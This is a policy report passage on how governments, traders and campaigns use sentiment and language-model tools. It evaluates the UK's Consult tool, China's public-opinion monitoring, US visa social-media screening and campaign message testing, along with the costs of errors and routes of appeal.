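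| Did the White House confirm it? | Stops it | Stops it |

Counting the outlets that carry a report fails when one copies another. A better check would trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Waiting for confirmation filters out both false reports, but it also misses true ones that nobody will confirm, such as an early report of takeover talks. Waiting would have had little downside on 9 April 2025, when Trump announced the real pause himself.

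A limit on trade size would reduce the money moved by false reports that get through. If an agent could use only 10% of its $20,000 to trade on unconfirmed news, each false report would move $2,000 instead of $16,000. Across 10,000 agents, the total would fall from $160 million to $20 million. The limit has to cover all unconfirmed news combined, because otherwise an attacker could move the full $16,000 per agent by sending eight false reports.

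The owner of an agent may have little reason to adopt such a limit on trade size alone. For example, an agent might trade $16,000 on each urgent report, gaining 1% ($160) if the report is true and losing 3% ($480) if it is false. If 5 of every 100 reports are false, the agent makes 95 × $160 − 5 × $480 = $12,800. With $2,000 trades, it makes only $1,600. Smaller trades are better for the owner here only if more than a quarter of urgent reports are false. Because larger trades make the market less stable for everyone, brokers or regulators would probably have to impose the limit.

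US exchanges already halt all share trading if the S&P 500 drops 7% in a day. This safeguard would not have helped in either case, because the 2013 fall was far too small and the rule doesn't apply to rises like the one in 2025.

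## Evidence from governments and political campaigns

Unlike traders, governments and campaigns can't quickly tell when a sentiment score is useless, because nobody sees how the public would have reacted to a different decision. The evidence comes mostly from leaked documents, court cases and tests that compare scores with the judgments of human readers.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone can comment on a proposal, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, uses a large language model to sort the written answers by theme. Officials then write a report and ministers decide what to do.

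The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT*, an official record of the tool published in May 2025, describes the process:

1. The model adds background to the consultation question.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The department calls this sentiment analysis, but it is a measure of stance.
3. It suggests themes for batches of answers that have the same label.
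4. It merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally.
5. It assigns each answer to the themes it mentions and gives a reason.

In live use, officials review the list of themes before the last step.

For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice". Because the wording is neutral, counting this theme doesn't show how many of the people who raised it oppose the plan, so officials also need the stance labels. In an early test on 200 answers to each of three questions, those labels matched a senior adviser's about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two other advisers' labels did.

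### The evaluations

Consult's first live test was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received over 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) compared Consult's themes with those that officials settled on after checking every response. The study calculated an F1 score for each answer and averaged the scores. If Consult finds two of an answer's three themes and adds no wrong ones, that answer scores 0.8.

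The second evaluation covered a review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. A third, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a consultation on disability and health benefits.

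| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Benefits reform | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The water review has two scores because two groups of reviewers took part. The government also states that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult could match either group. Consult could agree with both groups only when they agreed with each other, so its average agreement with a single group was at most (83% + 55%) / 2 = 69%.

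In Scotland, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, and that the reviewers' changes hardly affected the ranking. Most themes stayed close to their original rank, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. On Makinson and colleagues' example question, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

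### What agreement with reviewers does not test

In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. Any label they left unchanged counted as agreement, even a doubtful one. People tend to stay close to a suggested answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The typical review took 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 in the benefits evaluation.

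The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much anchoring could matter. The department and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool, which had an F1 score of 0.75 against labels that people had assigned without seeing the tool's, and 0.93 when people started from the tool's labels. Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions and the second covered only 720 responses.

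When reviewers start from Consult's labels, Consult also looks better compared with people. Suppose two reviewers receive the same labels and each corrects a different 20% of the responses. Consult then matches each reviewer on 80% of responses, but the reviewers match each other on only 60%. Consult would seem to agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other, even if every correction fixed a real mistake.

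Another weakness of the benefits figures is that the test changed between its two stages. In the first, pairs of reviewers checked one set of responses. Experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and single reviewers checked Consult on a larger set. If the feedback made the themes clearer, reviewers might also have agreed more with each other in the second stage. On responses from an outside campaign, Consult's F1 was 0.46 and 0.42 in the first stage, slightly below the 0.48 between reviewers, and 0.86 in the second. Such a large increase suggests that the score depends heavily on how the test is run.

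Labels can also match perfectly even when the list of themes omits an important one. Scottish reviewers marked 793 responses as containing a theme missing from the list, while Consult marked 47. Some of the 793 were mistakes or negative responses that reviewers couldn't place elsewhere. Reviewers later found most of the missing themes on a longer list that Consult had produced and then condensed, so keeping more of that list might have prevented part of the problem. The transport department's tool, working without human help, found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified.

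F1 also does not show whether the totals are too high or too low. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their judgment Consult's counts were too low overall. The Incubator found almost identical accuracy for people with and without a disability, which is good evidence against one kind of bias but doesn't rule out worse results for people who write in dialect or in a second language.

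None of these tests checks who responded. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four organised campaigns. The transport department advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage, because respondents choose to take part and do not represent the public.

Sentiment measurements may include responses that no person wrote. The UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as bot-generated and excluded them, according to Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Almost all the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Had they been included, even software that classified the sentiment of every response correctly would have reported overwhelming opposition.

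### Whether Consult has changed a decision

The UK government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The published material doesn't show whether the tool changed what the Commission recommended. The recommendation did not depend on Consult's counts alone. The Commission's experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, and it considered two of the four campaigns separately because they did not follow its questionnaire.

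The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced in May 2025 that officials would soon stop checking every response to major consultations. The tool's use has expanded more slowly than that suggested. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult*, the tool was closed to new consultations in September 2026, with a few live tests under way and a wider rollout planned for 2027.

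### Local plans and outside criticism

Local councils are testing a different tool, PlanAI, on comments about where to allow building. The University of Liverpool developed it with the planning service for Greater Cambridge, using 15 years of local consultation data. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. Five more authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes, began testing it in early 2026. A Liverpool professor involved in the project says it has worked well in all of them, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

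PlanAI groups comments by policy or site and does not score their tone. Greater Cambridge also uses a related tool that summarises a comment as the person submits it and lets them amend the summary. This tests whether the writer agrees with the tool's interpretation, which the Consult evaluations did not do.

Critics argue that better accuracy would not settle how governments should use such tools. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* objects that every summary determines which views an institution sees and which disappear. It calls for each conclusion to be traceable to the original comments and open to challenge by the people who made them. Leam's *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026) describes research in which Turobov and Coyle tried four ways of using language models on 63 United Nations documents. They found no technical rule for choosing among the four, so officials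 have to justify the choice themselves.

The public seems cautiously favourable. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes discussions with 144 people, held in collaboration with the Incubator. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about Consult, but only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and 85% considered human oversight a necessary safeguard. Participants worried about how the model would handle slang and sarcasm, and more than three quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate it.

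### China's opinion-monitoring industry

In China, officials and companies buy regular reports on *yuqing*, or "public sentiment". Monitoring firms and state media, including the website of the *People's Daily*, collect posts and news, count them, score their tone and warn clients about complaints that are spreading. In 2013, *The Beijing News* reported that about two million people did this work. Many were analysts who searched for keywords and wrote reports, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work was automated.

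Local officials decide what to do with much of this information. They can fix the problem, answer the complaint, have posts removed or refer the matter to their superiors. Those superiors judge them partly on whether they keep order, so a visible grievance can damage an official's career. This gives officials reason both to solve problems early and to hide them.

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu tested the first incentive by sending requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government or to organise a protest. The experiment tested responses to direct messages, not to sentiment scores.

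### Why a ruler might tolerate criticism

A government without free elections or an independent press has trouble finding out which of its officials are corrupt and where people are angry. Qin, Strömberg and Wu argue in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017) that open criticism online can supply this information. The same posts can help people organise against the government, so it has to weigh what it learns against the risk of protest. It might leave complaints about a mayor online but remove calls to gather outside the mayor's office.

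A study of 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, found millions that discussed protests and even more that made explicit accusations of corruption. The posts helped predict protests and which officials would later be charged with corruption, so authorities could have learned useful information by reading them.

That does not show that the government allowed the posts in order to learn from them. It may have been unable to delete them all, or Weibo may have protected its business by removing as little as it could. In a 2013 study of Chinese censorship, King, Pan and Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This is what we would expect if the government wanted to learn from criticism, but also if it cared most about stopping protests. The Weibo data end in 2013, when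 the government was tightening control over prominent users, so they are a poor guide to what it tolerates in 2026.

Some posts did lead to action. In 2012, Weibo users spotted Yang Dacai, a safety official in Shaanxi province, smiling at the scene of a fatal bus crash, then found photographs of him wearing different expensive watches. He lost his post and later went to prison for corruption. Public attention made the case hard to ignore, so officials could have acted without a sentiment score.

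### How officials distort what reaches the top

In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Chen compared internal reports that a local monitoring agency had sent to its superiors with the complaints people had posted online. They found that the agency rarely falsified information but systematically left out accusations of wrongdoing when these implicated lower-level officials or others tied to them by patronage.

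Suppose a city receives 200 complaints and 40 of them allege corruption. If the agency leaves 30 of those 40 out of its report, its superiors see 10 corruption complaints out of 170, or 6% instead of 20%. The percentage would be wrong even if every complaint in the report were genuine and correctly classified.

Higher authorities can find complaints that local agencies leave out of their reports by collecting posts themselves, but they can't recover posts that local officials have already had deleted or that people were too afraid to write. State-run posting also adds favourable comments to the posts that remain. The Pan and Chen study covers one locality, so it shows how the distortion works but not how common it is across China.

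### Security and immigration

A system that looks for threatening individuals gives scores to named people. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that US Customs and Border Protection had bought ONYX, a program from the Australian company Fivecast. Fivecast advertised that ONYX could detect sentiment and emotions such as anger and disgust in online posts. 404 Media did not link any decision about a traveller to an emotion score.

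404 Media also reported that ICE had used a search tool from the company Giant Oak to look for online speech "derogatory" to the United States. The tool ranked material for an analyst to review. These reports are three years old and don't show whether either agency still uses the same features.

In 2017, ICE wanted software that would predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society or commit crimes. After 54 computing experts objected that no method could do this reliably, ICE dropped the automated predictions in 2018. The monitoring contract described in the first section is technically more modest, but it includes a count of negative references to ICE and so still tracks criticism alongside threats.

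The US government expanded its screening of online speech in 2025. The State Department told consular officers to check student visa applicants' online accounts for hostility towards the United States, including its culture and government. Axios reported that the department would use AI to help find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. In September, ICE bought monitoring software from Zignal Labs under a $5.7 million contract.

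The clearest evidence of an effect on decisions comes from a 2025 trial over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts had reviewed a list of more than 5,000 people, many of them from Canary Mission, a website that names people it accuses of hatred of Israel and Jews. Their reports went to the State Department. In September, a federal judge ruled that the policy violated the constitutional right to free speech. The case shows that political speech could put someone at risk of deportation, but people and an activist website chose the names, and the testimony did not concern a sentiment classifier.

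Error figures are scarce. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2017 that the department's trials of social media screening lacked criteria for judging whether they worked. Neither border nor immigration officials appear to have published an error rate for sentiment scores since then.

Because dangerous applicants are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier would mostly flag harmless people. If 100 of 100,000 applicants were dangerous, a program that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 80 dangerous people and 4,995 harmless ones. A tool that detects anger would probably do worse, since most angry people are harmless and a dangerous person can write calmly.

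### Campaigns

A campaign can score the sentiment of posts about a candidate, a speech or an issue, and its managers can use the scores to decide whether to keep a message. Companies that sell this service describe what their software can do and how many clients they have, but these descriptions do not show that a score changed a message. Campaigns have little reason to publish the details.

In July 2024, Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, called leading Republicans "weird" on television. Clips of the remark spread quickly online, and Kamala Harris's campaign adopted the word within days. This well-documented change in the campaign's language seems to have needed no classifier, since staff could see on their phones that the word was popular. The spread of a clip measures attention, which is a poor guide to votes.

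Takahiro Anno's run for governor of Tokyo that summer comes closer to automated monitoring. Anno, a software engineer, used a language-model tool called Talk to the City to group online comments by argument, though it did not measure their tone. He published his manifesto on the programming site GitHub, where anyone could propose changes, and his team accepted some of them. This is a documented case of online feedback changing a platform, but the account comes from the campaign itself, and people proposed the changes directly. Anno finished fifth, with about 154,000 votes.

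Campaigns have better ways to choose a message than measuring sentiment. Future Forward, the main group funding advertisements for Harris, showed its advertisements to randomly chosen people and compared their answers with those of people who had not seen them. *The New York Times* reported that in one such test, a Trump advertisement attacking Harris over transgender issues moved viewers 2.7 points towards Trump. A sentiment index of posts about the advertisement could have been strongly negative, because its opponents would have posted the most.

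### What an error costs and who can challenge it

| Use | Likely harm from an error | Notice | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK consultations | A miscounted or missing theme | Official records describe the tool | Officials approve themes and may check labels | Through the department or the courts |
| Chinese monitoring | A hidden grievance, or punishment of a critic | Little | Officials, who may be the subject of the complaint | Petitions, which often return to local officials |
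| US visa screening | A refused or cancelled visa | Applicants know about the check, but may not learn which post mattered | A consular officer decides on applications | Very limited for applicants abroad |
| Campaigns | A badly chosen message | Usually none | Campaign staff | None |

Classification errors in a consultation can partly cancel out in the total, and a random hand-labelled sample can correct much of the remaining error. Neither helps a person whose visa depends on a single joke that was misclassified. An F1 of 0.8 may therefore be good enough to rank the main themes in 50,000 responses but far too low to judge an individual.

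Human review also protects less than the table shows if the reviewer sees the machine's label first. An officer making a decision about a person should read the original post and its context before seeing any score. A second officer could do the same for every refusal.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives Consult no appeals process of its own because, it says, the tool makes no decisions. People can complain to the department that ran the consultation. English courts require public bodies to consider responses conscientiously, and can overturn a decision if a public body fails to do so. The science department acknowledges legal concerns about how to meet that duty when AI reads the responses first.

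A US visa applicant abroad has much less protection, because courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal. The applicant can usually apply again, but without knowing which post led to the refusal, they can't explain a mistranslation or point out that the account belongs to someone else. Telling applicants which post counted against them would let them correct such mistakes, but it could also show dangerous applicants what to hide.

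In consultations, participants can check the interpretation of their views earlier and at little cost. Greater Cambridge's editable summaries are one example. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes another, Dembrane, a tool that records group discussions and analyses them while the participants are still present, so that they can challenge its interpretation. Neither approach reaches people who did not take part, and officials can still ignore a summary that its author has approved.
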